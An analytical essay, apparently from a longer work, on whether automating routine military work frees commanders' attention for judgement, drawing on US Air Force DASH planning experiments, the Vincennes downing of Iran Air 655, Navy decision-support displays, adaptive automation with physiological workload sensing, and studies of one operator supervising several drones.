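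Software seems well suited to preventing an error like this. It could compare every entry with diplomatic lists, business directories and recent images, and flag any discrepancies, without the lapses in attention that repetitive work causes in people. Relieving people of this work would also improve the commander's judgement, because a commander deciding whether to bomb an arms agency needs to know that the building contains one.

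Even so, satellite images don't show some changes, such as when a depot becomes a clinic but keeps the same walls and roof. The age at which an entry can no longer justify a strike also depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is the comparison of *A* and *B* again. Someone makes this judgement once, when writing the policy, rather than for every entry, so the routine work can mostly be separated from it. The larger risk here is premature automation, since the aim is clear and the data may be years old.

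### Framing the options

In each of these cases the software does its work before the decision. An article in E-International Relations (2022) argues that this early work can take significant elements of control away from people. It criticises the habit of treating a decision as a single moment rather than the product of a process. A staff chooses what information to collect, which reports to believe, which options to develop and how to compare them, and the commander picks from the options that remain. If software does part of the staff's work, its design affects the outcome, even if the commander chooses freely among those options.

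The article's example is the decision point, a moment in an operation when the staff expects the commander to face a key choice. Before the operation, US Army and Marine Corps staffs list these points in a table, with the events that signal each one and the available courses of action. Software that monitors incoming reports and alerts the commander when a decision point arrives doesn't choose a course of action, but it does determine when the commander looks at the table and which row gets attention. If the enemy has staged the events as a deception, the commander may carefully weigh options that don't fit the actual situation.

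Software can also compare the plans. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes a design in which an AI wargame plays out each plan. The system then compares the plans by criteria such as probability of success, estimated damage and reliability, and recommends the best one. The designers want it to explain how it derived each outcome and in which phases a plan does well or badly. These explanations would help a commander assess the plans on the screen, but they would not cover plans the software never generated or aims nobody turned into criteria, such as leaving a bridge intact for the civilians who will need it after the war.

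But commanders have always chosen from options that other people prepared, and human staffs also leave options out, often from habit. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who tested planning software for the US Air Force, gives an example in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. When he needs to investigate something, he immediately thinks of the RC-135, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting anyone in danger. Software can widen his choice by listing the satellite too.

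Framing is neither new nor always harmful, but it is harder to correct when software does it. A commander can ask a staff officer what else the staff considered, and a good officer will have guessed what the commander would want to know. Different staffs also overlook different things, while headquarters that run the same software are likely to share the same gaps.

The officers developing these tools recognise that people can play a larger or smaller part in preparing a decision. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team responsible, contrasts a person who helps create the decision with one who receives recommendations that the computer has triaged, prioritised and sequenced, and who "will then just make some final decisions". He calls the second person "on the loop". The usual definition does not capture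 this distinction, because it counts anyone who makes the final decision as in the loop.

### The US Air Force's planning experiments

The Air Force has tried to separate routine work from judgement in unusual detail. Its 2022 Transformational Model for Decision Advantage splits command and control into 52 functions, each a specific decision. Thirteen of them belong to battle management, the direction of aircraft and weapons during an operation. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model, wants machines to do most of the computing so that people have more time for moral decisions and creative solutions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*.

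Some of the Air Force's 52 functions still contain both routine work and high-level judgement. According to SIGNAL Media, one of them, "perceive actionable entity", determines which actions against an object are possible, permissible and desirable. Whether a strike is possible depends largely on fuel and range, but whether it is desirable depends on the purpose of the operation. A tool that automates the whole function therefore takes over some judgement too.

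In 2025 the Air Force tested software for three of these functions in Las Vegas, in experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and an Air Force team wrote the tools within about two weeks with advice from operators, who then used them in simulated battles.

The Air Force's DASH-1 experiment covered "perceive actionable entity". A US and Canadian staff played one scenario without AI tools and then a similar one with them. With the tools, they made decisions seven times as fast and found three times as many valid solutions, and machine errors were "on par with human error", according to the Air Force's initial analysis in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the staff always played without the tools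 first.

DASH-2, in July 2025, focused on matching weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). Per plan, the software was roughly 400 times as fast. But not all of its plans would have worked. Claude gave the example of a plan that paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy weather (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

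This was a mistake in routine work, because whether an infrared sensor can see through cloud is a technical question. Claude said that the programmers hadn't had time to build in all the checks. DASH-2 is therefore evidence against premise 2, at least for software written in a fortnight, but has little bearing on premise 1. It also shows why a person who only reviews plans needs expertise. The plan looked sensible, and to reject it a reviewer had to know how the weapon found its target and think to ask about the weather.

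The official account was more favourable. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single correction would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Ohlund put the speed gain at sixteen-fold, far less than Claude's figures imply, so the two men were presumably measuring different things.

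The tools ranked these solutions, partly by the commander's intent, and often gave reasons for the ranking. Because there were 300 to choose from in the middle of a battle, the choice depended mostly on the ranking, as it would with a target list too long to read.

### How good were the plans?

In DASH-3, in September 2025, the software had to build whole plans, including the refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance that support a strike. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the results that the Air Force has publicised most. The systems could generate plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's plans were "viable". The American, Canadian and British operators typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable.

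These figures compare the best machine with typical people. Seven teams built tools, and the best of seven will usually look better than the average, partly through luck. A fairer test would compare the best system with the best human team, or the middle system with the middle team, but the Air Force's published results include neither comparison.

Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified approximations of what operators normally use. The operators and the AI tools received about 20 pages of briefing beforehand, and under pressure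 the operators forgot or misremembered parts of it.

The company behind the best system had also prepared the briefing for its software by standardising the data, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written passages. The 97 percent was therefore partly due to careful clerical work that people did before timing began. In a war, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the enemy fielded a new jammer or a base changed its stocks.

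The figure also doesn't show that the developers had fixed the weather problem from DASH-2. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A system could replan well around a closed airfield and still send an infrared weapon into cloud.

The biggest gap concerns how the plans were scored. The Air Force's request for proposals, posted on BidNet Direct, lists the planned measures, including speed, correctness, completeness, missed opportunities for a decision and the operator's confidence in the solution, but doesn't define what counts as a viable plan. In their public statements, Air Force officials haven't explained who scored the plans, how many plans they scored, or whether the scorers knew which ones came from software. No paper with the underlying data appears to have come out by October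 2026.

Ohlund said the systems considered risk, fuel, time limits, routes and the mix of forces. Going by this list, "viable" probably means that a force could carry out the plan without breaking an obvious tactical rule. If so, DASH-3 is decent evidence for premise 2 on questions of feasibility, though the setting suited the machine. A feasible plan can still be a bad idea, since a raid might have enough fuel and the right weapons but provoke a country that the commander wanted to keep out of the war.

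The Air Force went further in May 2026 by linking three tools in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, another ranked the weapons or other capabilities for doing it, and a third built plans around the best matches. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and now completed five or six. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that Ohlund said afterwards the analysis was still under way.

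Chaining tools together makes both premises harder to satisfy. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects anything in between, all three are right in only about 73 percent of cases. Each tool's framing also carries over to the next, so an action that the first tool leaves out never reaches the tool that builds plans.

A later DASH round also lacks figures on viability. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where operators must weigh trade-offs. Such problems would test premise 1 far better than the earlier rounds did, but they would be harder to score because two experienced commanders might reasonably choose opposite plans.

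### Choosing from a machine's list

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied what happens when a computer gives experts a plan. Airline pilots used one of three versions of a planning tool to change a flight's route in response to problems such as storms ahead. With the simplest version, pilots sketched routes on a map and the computer calculated consequences such as fuel use and arrival time. Another version also let them set limits on conditions such as turbulence and ask the computer for a route that met them. The most automated version had all these features and also proposed a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem.

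When the computer recommended a poor route, pilots who saw the recommendation at the outset were more likely to choose that route than pilots who had to start by themselves. Seeing it early affected how they assessed the situation as well as how they compared the alternatives. This matters for decision support because the usual safeguard is to have an expert review the machine's plan, and here the plan changed the judgement that the reviewer used to assess it.

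Timing seems to be part of the explanation. Both of the more automated versions could generate routes, but one required the pilot to frame a request first. Kahn and colleagues also had participants commit to an answer before seeing any advice. Planning software for a busy headquarters tends to present plans before anyone has had time to think, because that speed is its selling point.

Offering ten plans instead of one should help, since the person choosing can see alternatives. However, software only estimates how good each plan is, and the plan with the highest estimate tends to be one that it has overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem. If all the plans are equally good and the estimates have normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is on average about 0.85 standard deviations too high with three plans, and about 2.9 too high with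 300.

Plans differ in quality, so searching through more of them may turn up a better one. But the top-ranked plan will usually be worse than the software rates it, and the search favours plans that benefit from whatever the software leaves out. For example, a tool that ignores cloud will overrate infrared weapons in bad weather, so it will rank plans that use them too high.

A long list of plans also requires experienced commanders to compare options, which they seldom do under pressure. The fire commanders Klein studied mostly assessed one option at a time. Western armies teach staffs to compare several courses of action, which makes sense when the situation is unfamiliar and there is time. But if a commander has recognised the situation correctly, nine further plans may only cause delay. The list could help a commander who has misread the situation, provided that the plans are based on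 a different reading and aren't minor variations on one idea.

Developers have not settled how to present such lists. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) concludes that software can feasibly support decisions during a ground battle, but leaves open, among other questions, how to group the results clearly and how the system and the decision-maker should interact. Those questions would have to be answered before anyone could claim that faster plans lead to better decisions.

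Operators can revise a plan instead of accepting it as it stands. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and used them as a starting point. Revising a plan is a more active role than picking from a list, and it lets operators add what the software missed. It works only if they can tell which parts of the plan are wrong, and Layton and his colleagues' research with pilots suggests that this may be harder once they have adopted the rest.

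### Where the boundary holds

Routine work can be separated from judgement most reliably when people can check the software's answer against the world and the answer depends on few choices about values. Examples include working out whether a tanker aircraft can reach a meeting point and whether a database has the wrong address for an embassy. A threat ranking is the opposite case, because people can't check it without first deciding what they want to protect, which requires them to make the high-level judgement themselves.

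Much of the work between routine tasks and high-level judgement can be separated only after someone has made some judgements in advance. A commander who sets the confidence threshold for software to label an aircraft hostile, and the circumstances in which it may do so, turns later identifications into routine work. Armed forces already do something similar when they write rules of engagement. In both cases, people make the judgement earlier, when they have more time to think but know less about the particular case.

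As systems improve, they will take over more prediction. They have already taken over recognising vehicles in images, and there is no reason to expect their mistakes about cloud to last. Better prediction doesn't determine how to weigh a lost airliner against a missed attacker, so these improvements extend premise 2 but do little to support premise 1.

Software could, however, learn from a commander's past decisions and predict the next one. If it predicted well enough, it might seem to have automated judgement. Relying on these predictions could be acceptable for frequent, similar choices, such as which convoy gets fuel first, because the software would have many examples to learn from and the commander could correct occasional mistakes. Decisions to attack a defended town are rarer, and each differs from the last in important ways. Predictions are least reliable in new situations, where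 the commander might well have changed his or her mind.

After each of these shifts, the software keeps applying a choice that someone made earlier. For example, a threshold set for a quiet border can remain in force when the border is no longer quiet and the officer who set it has moved to another post.

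## Supporting attention with displays, workload sensing and adaptive automation

Software can do its routine work correctly and still leave the people in charge with too little attention to judge its results. This contradicts Premise 3, that relief from routine work frees attention for judgement. In the best-documented counterexample, a warship's crew shot down an airliner that the ship's radar had tracked accurately until the missiles hit.

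### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers and displays and tracks many targets at once.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) uses the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the airliner's seven minutes in the air. The ship's Aegis system detected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military traffic, and recorded a steady climb. The only transponder signal it recorded from the aircraft was Mode III, which airliners use. The ship's crew nevertheless came to believe that an F-14 fighter was diving at them.

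The F-14 identification came from a mistake with a separate device. The sailor responsible for identification had a box that queried transponders in an area he selected. He set it when the airliner took off and left it for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew towards the ship, the box kept querying the area around the airfield and picked up a Mode II reply, which only military aircraft send. Investigators thought the reply could have come from an aircraft on the ground, because the atmosphere was carrying signals unusually far that day. The reply's code matched one that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The sailor announced a possible F-14, and a colleague attached that label to the airliner's track on the large screens the captain used.

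Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft, though accounts of what it identified have differed. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that identifying the type remained "a matter for human judgment". The screen showed "F-14" only because a person had entered it. Before the findings came out, defence officials had spoken of a fast, descending aircraft, and the Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End* had asked whether the ship's electronics gave the crew wrong information.

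The crew also had a chance to catch the mistake. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the flight schedule and reported no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule involved two time zones. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to show he had heard.

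The belief that the aircraft was diving is harder to explain. When it was about 15 nautical miles away and climbing through 11,000 feet, a sailor began reporting over the internal voice circuit that it was descending, although his own console showed the correct altitude. The investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts the data to fit it. They also thought he might have confused range with altitude, or read out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes. Several crew members later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Investigators traced one of these memories to the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile struck.

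The large screens could not show changes in altitude. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number on a smaller display, remember it and compare it with the next reading. The captain was busy fighting Iranian gunboats, with one of his two main guns jammed and the ship turning hard, and he habitually left the console figures to others. His air-warfare officer passed on the spoken reports without looking at the figures directly in front of him.

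The reviewing officers disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft was still closing on the ship and hadn't answered any warnings. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

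The captain of the frigate Sides, which was about 18 miles away and didn't have Aegis, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, in part because it was emitting no fighter radar and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. The comparison is rough because the aircraft wasn't heading for the Sides and the ship wasn't under fire.

The title of Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* sums up the leaked findings a little too simply. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the query box follow the selected aircraft. Aegis had automated the tracking, but operators still had to do small clerical tasks correctly while under fire, and each change would have removed one of them.

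### Displays that set out the evidence

Fogarty and Crist also called for research on how stress affects crews. According to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, the Navy began its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme because of the Vincennes and Stark incidents. In 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly hit the Stark, an American frigate, whose crew never fired in defence. The programme therefore had to help officers avoid both shooting too readily and reacting too late.

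*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes a prototype screen with six parts for the captain and the tactical action officer. One part plots an aircraft's recent height, speed and course, along with the ranges of its weapons and the ship's, so an officer can see that the aircraft is climbing without having to remember any numbers. Another part shows a bar for each response the rules call for, such as a radio warning, marking the earliest and latest times it would work. The designers added these bars because most of the mistakes officers made in earlier simulations came from forgetting to do things.

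The part most relevant to judgement is the "basis for assessment", which takes a hypothesis, threat or non-threat, and lists the evidence for it, the evidence against it and the assumptions someone would have to accept to believe it anyway. It draws on research showing that people faced with conflicting evidence build a story that accounts for all of it. In tests, naval officers had tended to favour evidence for what they already believed. For Iran Air 655, the evidence for "threat" might have included the airfield, the aircraft's course towards the ship and its silence. The evidence against would have been its climb and civilian code, and the assumptions would have included that a fighter pilot was imitating an airliner.

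The designers wanted most of the screen to show officers why an action might be needed instead of just telling them to take it, and they kept the raw data available on request. But the prototype also labelled each aircraft a threat or non-threat and ranked them all by priority, so it wasn't a pure information aid under the four-stage model.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998), in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, tested the prototype with eight expert Navy teams, who used either their existing system alone or that system with the prototype added. With the prototype, teams sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. The drop in messages matters because the internal voice circuits on the Vincennes were so crowded that people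 struggled to get information across.

This is good evidence that a better display helps experienced officers understand a situation and act on it. It is weaker evidence that the display would prevent the error that started the programme, since none of the three measures covers mistaken attacks on airliners. The prototype also received its data directly from the computer that generated the scenarios. On the Vincennes, the worst piece of evidence came from an operator's mistake, and a display that listed it under "evidence for" could have made the F-14 identification even more convincing.

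### Automation that switches itself on

A display of this kind stays the same whether the officer is idle or overwhelmed. Adaptive automation changes what the software does when a measurement crosses a limit, then returns the work to the officer when the measurement is back to normal.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* classifies the possible triggers for adaptive automation. The simplest is an event. In one proposal, all of an aircraft's defences come on when a particular attack sequence begins. This suits tactics that planners can specify in advance, but it takes no account of how the pilot is coping. A system can also measure performance, for example by checking how many changes on a map the operator notices. Such measures may take from tens of seconds to many minutes to reveal a problem. Signals from the brain, heart or eyes respond faster,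 but are harder to collect from someone who is running and sweating. Designers can also use a model to predict when a typical operator will be overloaded, or combine several triggers.

The software might adapt by taking over a task, moving to a higher level of automation, holding back messages or replacing text with graphics. In a 1997 experiment by Brian Hilburn and his colleagues, military air traffic controllers used an aid that worked out descent paths. Measurements of their pupils and heart rhythm indicated less strain when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. The constant aid may have added strain in light traffic by giving controllers one more thing to watch.

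Parasuraman and his colleagues ran a closer test of premise 3, also published in 2007. Participants identified targets from an uninhabited aircraft, rerouted a ground robot, answered radio messages and watched a map for changes. In one condition, they did all four tasks themselves. In another, software took over identifying the targets at a set point in the mission. In the adaptive condition, the software took over at that point only for participants who had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map.

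Both kinds of automation reduced workload and helped people notice more changes. The adaptive version helped more, although some participants in that condition may never have received the aid. Answers to questions about the threat from enemy units followed the same pattern. Here, relieving people of one task improved their understanding of the wider situation, which is a large part of what a commander needs to judge well. However, the participants didn't have to decide how to respond to the threat.

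The main danger is unexpected switching. Charles Billings and David Woods warned in 1994 that operators may be unable to predict an adaptive system. An operator who doesn't know whether the software is currently identifying targets may duplicate its work or leave it undone. Sensor noise can also trigger switching. A workload sensor that takes a reading every ten seconds and is right 90 percent of the time will be wrong about 36 times an hour. Designers can average the readings, or set the workload level that turns the automation off well below the level that turns it on, but both make the system slower to respond. That delay matters when time is short, as it was for the captain of the Vincennes, who had less than four minutes between hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

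The alternative is adaptable automation, in which the operator does the switching. It is more predictable, but it gives operators another decision to make when they are busiest. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that early systems should either require the operator's approval for a change or announce a change that the operator can cancel, except for some emergency responses that protect the crew.

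### Reading the soldier's workload

The US defence research agency DARPA funded the most ambitious attempt to trigger adaptive automation with physiological signals, a programme called Augmented Cognition. Its manager, Schmorrow, came from the Navy's work on displays. His thesis, *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Schmorrow, 1998), assessed the TADMUS prototype.

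Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2005), in *A Joint Human-Automation Cognitive System to Support Rapid Decision-Making in Hostile Environments*, describe the system that Honeywell built for foot soldiers. It began with five gauges. Three of them estimated workload:

- An engagement index divided the strength of fast brain waves (beta) by that of slower ones (alpha plus theta), recorded through electrodes on the scalp.
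- An arousal meter used the intervals between heartbeats.
- A stress gauge combined heart rate, pupil size and a detail of the heart's electrical signal.

The other two gauges estimated whether a soldier could take in a message. One measured the brain's response to a tone played just before the message, and the other measured brain activity at two points on the scalp.

The system treated workload as high if any one of the first three gauges read high, because different gauges worked for different people. This rule catches more overload but produces more false alarms. If each gauge wrongly read high one time in ten, independently of the others, the combined reading would be wrong about 27 percent of the time when workload was normal. A later version replaced the rules with three statistical classifiers that voted on the brain signals.

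Honeywell then built four kinds of help, which it called mitigations, and each had a drawback that influenced when it switched on or off.

| Mitigation | What it did | Cost and how the designers handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Communications scheduler | Repeated or highlighted urgent messages and sent minor ones to a tablet | Later messages made no sense without the deferred ones, so it stayed on until the soldier had read them |
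| Tactile navigation | Guided the soldier with vibrations from a belt | Switching off midway left people lost, so it ran until they reached safety |
| Medical evacuation agent | Filled in most of an evacuation request | It dropped detail and reduced awareness of the team's condition, so it came on only in severe overload |
| Target identification agent | Marked possible targets in images | It could be less accurate than an alert person, so it came on when attention lapsed |

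The evacuation agent shows that seemingly routine work can still inform the person doing it. Reading out a casualty report is tedious, and the form covers what the helicopter crew most needs, but a squad leader who talks through the casualties also learns who can still fight.

The first evaluation put 12 people in a simulated town, where they had to navigate, tell friend from foe and answer the radio. The gauges triggered repeats of 72 percent of the messages that people failed to acknowledge and about 24 percent of those they acknowledged. Some repeats of acknowledged messages may have been useful, since people can say "roger" without taking anything in. Situation awareness improved significantly under high workload.

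The second evaluation had 14 participants and used all four mitigations. The scheduler doubled scores for understanding messages, the belt cut evacuation time by 20 percent, and target identification improved by 30 percent. The evacuation agent improved the communication of critical information by 96 percent. Dorneich and colleagues also report that the belt reduced encounters with enemies by more than 350 percent. A reduction can't exceed 100 percent, so this presumably means that participants had several times as many encounters without the belt.

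A fourth evaluation, with six participants, is more informative because it reports the actual scores. People searching images for targets found 87 percent of them at a slow pace and 46 percent at a fast one. With the software's help, they found 61 percent at the fast pace. The help recovered a little over a third of the drop, so slowing the images down would have helped more.

Most of these comparisons were between having help and having none. They show that a vibrating belt helps people find their way, but not that electrodes are needed to decide when to turn it on. The third evaluation tested sensing more directly. Twelve people kept counts of friendly and enemy soldiers in a motion-capture laboratory while radio messages arrived, either at random or when the gauges suggested they had attention to spare. They scored more than 150 percent better on the memory tasks when the gauges were used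 to time the messages. This result supports sensing, but the study was small and was run by the company that built the system.

Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory made a similar comparison in 2007 with people operating simulated uninhabited aircraft. They trained a neural network on each operator's physiological signals to recognise overload. When the network detected overload, the simulation slowed the aircraft to give the operator more time. This improved performance more than giving the same help at random moments, and tailoring the system to the individual mattered. Slowing the aircraft is poorly suited to battle, though, because the enemy would not slow down as well.

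The Air Force laboratory still has this goal. In GovCIO Media's *Under Pentagon's Plans, There's An 'AI' in Team*, Mark Draper, a psychologist at the laboratory, describes software that would monitor people continually and take over tasks as needed, using sensors that need not touch the body. He presents this as a vision of the future, and the field conditions that worried researchers in 2007 are still the main difficulty.

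### Stimulating the brain directly

Some Air Force researchers have tried to improve attention directly with transcranial direct current stimulation, which passes a weak current, usually one or two milliamperes, through electrodes on the scalp. In a 2014 experiment, Lindsey McIntire and her colleagues kept volunteers awake overnight and found that stimulation preserved their performance on a vigilance task better than caffeine did. In another trial that year, the same laboratory reported that stimulation improved detection of problems in a simulated air traffic task.

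The wider evidence is much less encouraging. In 2015, Jared Horvath and his colleagues pooled studies of single stimulation sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on cognition. Other researchers objected to how the team had selected and combined the studies. Two years later, Jared Medina and Samuel Cason analyzed the distribution of p-values in published studies of cognition and working memory and found no good evidence of a real effect. McIntire's group has since reported that stimulating the vagus nerve through the skin of the neck benefits sleep-deprived people, but this is a different technique and needs its own replications. Even if one of these methods works, it would help a tired operator watch the screen for longer, which is useful on a night shift but has little to do with judging the information displayed.

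### Better decisions or more tasks

The experiments partially support premise 3. Good displays and well-timed help can free attention, and people sometimes use that attention to understand their situation better. The Navy's test of expert teams comes closest to showing better decisions, because it counted actions against real threats in the scenario. Most of the other results show only whether people remembered messages, found targets or noticed changes. Operators need to do these things to judge well, but they could do all of them and still choose badly.

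A direct test would give two groups the same number of decisions, relieve only one group of routine work, and have experts score the decisions without knowing which group had help. Some cases would need to be ones in which the right choice was to hold fire. The test would also have to keep the workload fixed, which armed forces seldom do.

Honeywell's system was for Future Force Warrior, a US Army programme whose planners expected better communications to let a squad cover as much ground as a platoon of several squads did at the time. The programme also aimed to have the lowest ranks make more decisions. Its planners had thus given soldiers extra work that would use up much of the attention the technology might save, before anyone had measured the saving. The Air Force planning team that finished five or six tasks in the time it used to need for one was also using its gains to do more work.

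There can be good reasons to increase output, even when doing so doesn't improve judgement. A squad that covers more ground may put fewer soldiers in danger, and a headquarters that handles more requests may get help to units that would otherwise have waited.

Before the Vincennes reached the Gulf, its captain had reorganised the crew so that his best air-warfare officer sat beside him to assess threats. The officer also had to relay reports on the sea and air battles to the task force by radio. Fogarty found that these combined duties had weakened the officer's ability to assess the aircraft independently, and recommended relieving him of the radio duty.

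## Extending control to many vehicles

Armed forces can also use the attention that automation saves to give drone operators more work. In the 2000s, the American Predator and Shadow drones each needed a crew of two. Planners wanted one person to direct several aircraft, with software flying them while the operator managed the mission. This is a harder test of premise 3 than a better display is, because each extra aircraft uses some of the attention that automation has freed.

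### From steering to supervising

In supervisory control, an operator directs machines by setting goals and intervening, instead of steering them continuously. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes a drone operator's work as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable. The next loop handles navigation by following a route, avoiding threats and reaching targets on time. The outermost loop manages the mission, including what to look at, what to attack and when to change the plan. The operator or the software also has to monitor fuel, engines and sensors.

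If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, so an operator who flies by hand has little attention left for the mission. All the multi-vehicle studies that Cummings and her colleagues reviewed automated the innermost loop. An operator flying one aircraft with a joystick turns away on learning of a new missile battery. When the operator has four aircraft on autopilot, the same news means moving a waypoint on a map and checking that the aircraft will still reach its target in time and that the detour hasn't put two aircraft over their targets at the same moment.

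Operators cannot always intervene from a distance. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) describe the difficulties in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, written for a NATO research group. Signals may take too long to arrive for the operator to steer directly, and a narrow data link can leave the operator with a "keyhole" view of the scene. If the link drops, the operator can neither notice a problem nor respond to it.

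### Estimating how many vehicles one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate how many vehicles one operator can control with a formula called fan-out, which uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run by itself before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring its performance back up.

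vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If the neglect time is 60 seconds and the interaction time is 15 seconds, an operator can control five vehicles. While one runs by itself, the operator can attend to the other four for 15 seconds each.

This assumes the operator never pauses. Each vehicle needs 15 seconds out of every 75, or 20 percent of the operator's time, so five vehicles take up all of it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard, the limit is three vehicles, because a fourth would bring the load to 80 percent.

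Cummings and Mitchell also correct the formula for waiting. A vehicle that needs help may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. They add this time to the interaction time:

vehicles per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting per interaction, the estimate drops from five vehicles to three. This result is presented as an upper limit, not a prediction. It also depends on the group size in the experiment that supplied the waiting times, since queues get longer as a group grows.

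Both versions of the formula treat the vehicles as identical and independent, and neither accounts for how difficult the decisions are. Fifteen seconds may be plenty for rerouting an aircraft around a storm but far too little for deciding whether the people beside a truck are fighters. If an operator approves strikes after three seconds instead of 15, the uncorrected estimate rises from five vehicles to 21, even though the operator is only thinking less about each strike. A force that set its crew sizes this way could conclude that operators had spare capacity when they were actually judging strikes poorly.

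One remedy is to tie operator capacity to mission performance, as *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (Cummings, Nehme and Crandall, 2007) does. Its model penalises fuel use, missed targets and delays. The model put the best number at two to four aircraft and predicted a significant decline in performance beyond about five. The listed penalties don't include attacking the wrong target, so even this estimate barely accounts for the operator's judgement.

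### Consent and exception

At level 5 of the ten-level scale, which researchers call management by consent, the machine waits for the operator's approval before acting. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes in time. Management by consent requires the operator to approve every action, so the number of approvals grows with the number of vehicles. Management by exception removes this task, but an operator watching several aircraft is more likely to miss the time limit for a veto.

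Cummings and Mitchell's waiting times came from an experiment with 12 people, nine of them officer cadets or serving officers. Each supervised four simulated aircraft sent to destroy air defences. Three people used each of four aids:

- The table listed the schedule as text, along with the next expected action.
- The timeline showed the same schedule as coloured bars.
- The adviser added warnings to the timeline about periods when several aircraft would need attention at once, and suggested moving a target's deadline.
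- The exception aid used the timeline and also armed and fired weapons by itself when the rules of engagement allowed, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Each participant flew one half-hour mission with seven unexpected events, such as new threats, and another with 13. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that participants coped with the quieter mission whichever of the four aids they had. In the busier one, scores fell and the adviser group did significantly worse than the others. Its members kept asking for later deadlines to smooth out the busy periods that the software predicted. They trusted predictions for 15 minutes ahead as much as those for the next five, and neglected aircraft that needed immediate help. The aid was meant to reduce their workload but gave them a new task, an effect that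 Dekker and Woods say designers overlook.

People who used the exception aid understood the current situation best, though the difference between the aids fell just short of significance. This fits premise 3, since they had fewer actions to perform and more time to look. But they were no better at anticipating what would happen next, and compared with the timeline and adviser groups, they attacked more targets that headquarters had cancelled. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias. However, the table group also made more of these errors, and the table did not fire by itself. With three people per aid, the differences in wrong attacks were not significant. Workload had a clearer effect, with seven targets wrongly destroyed in the busier missions and one in the quieter ones.

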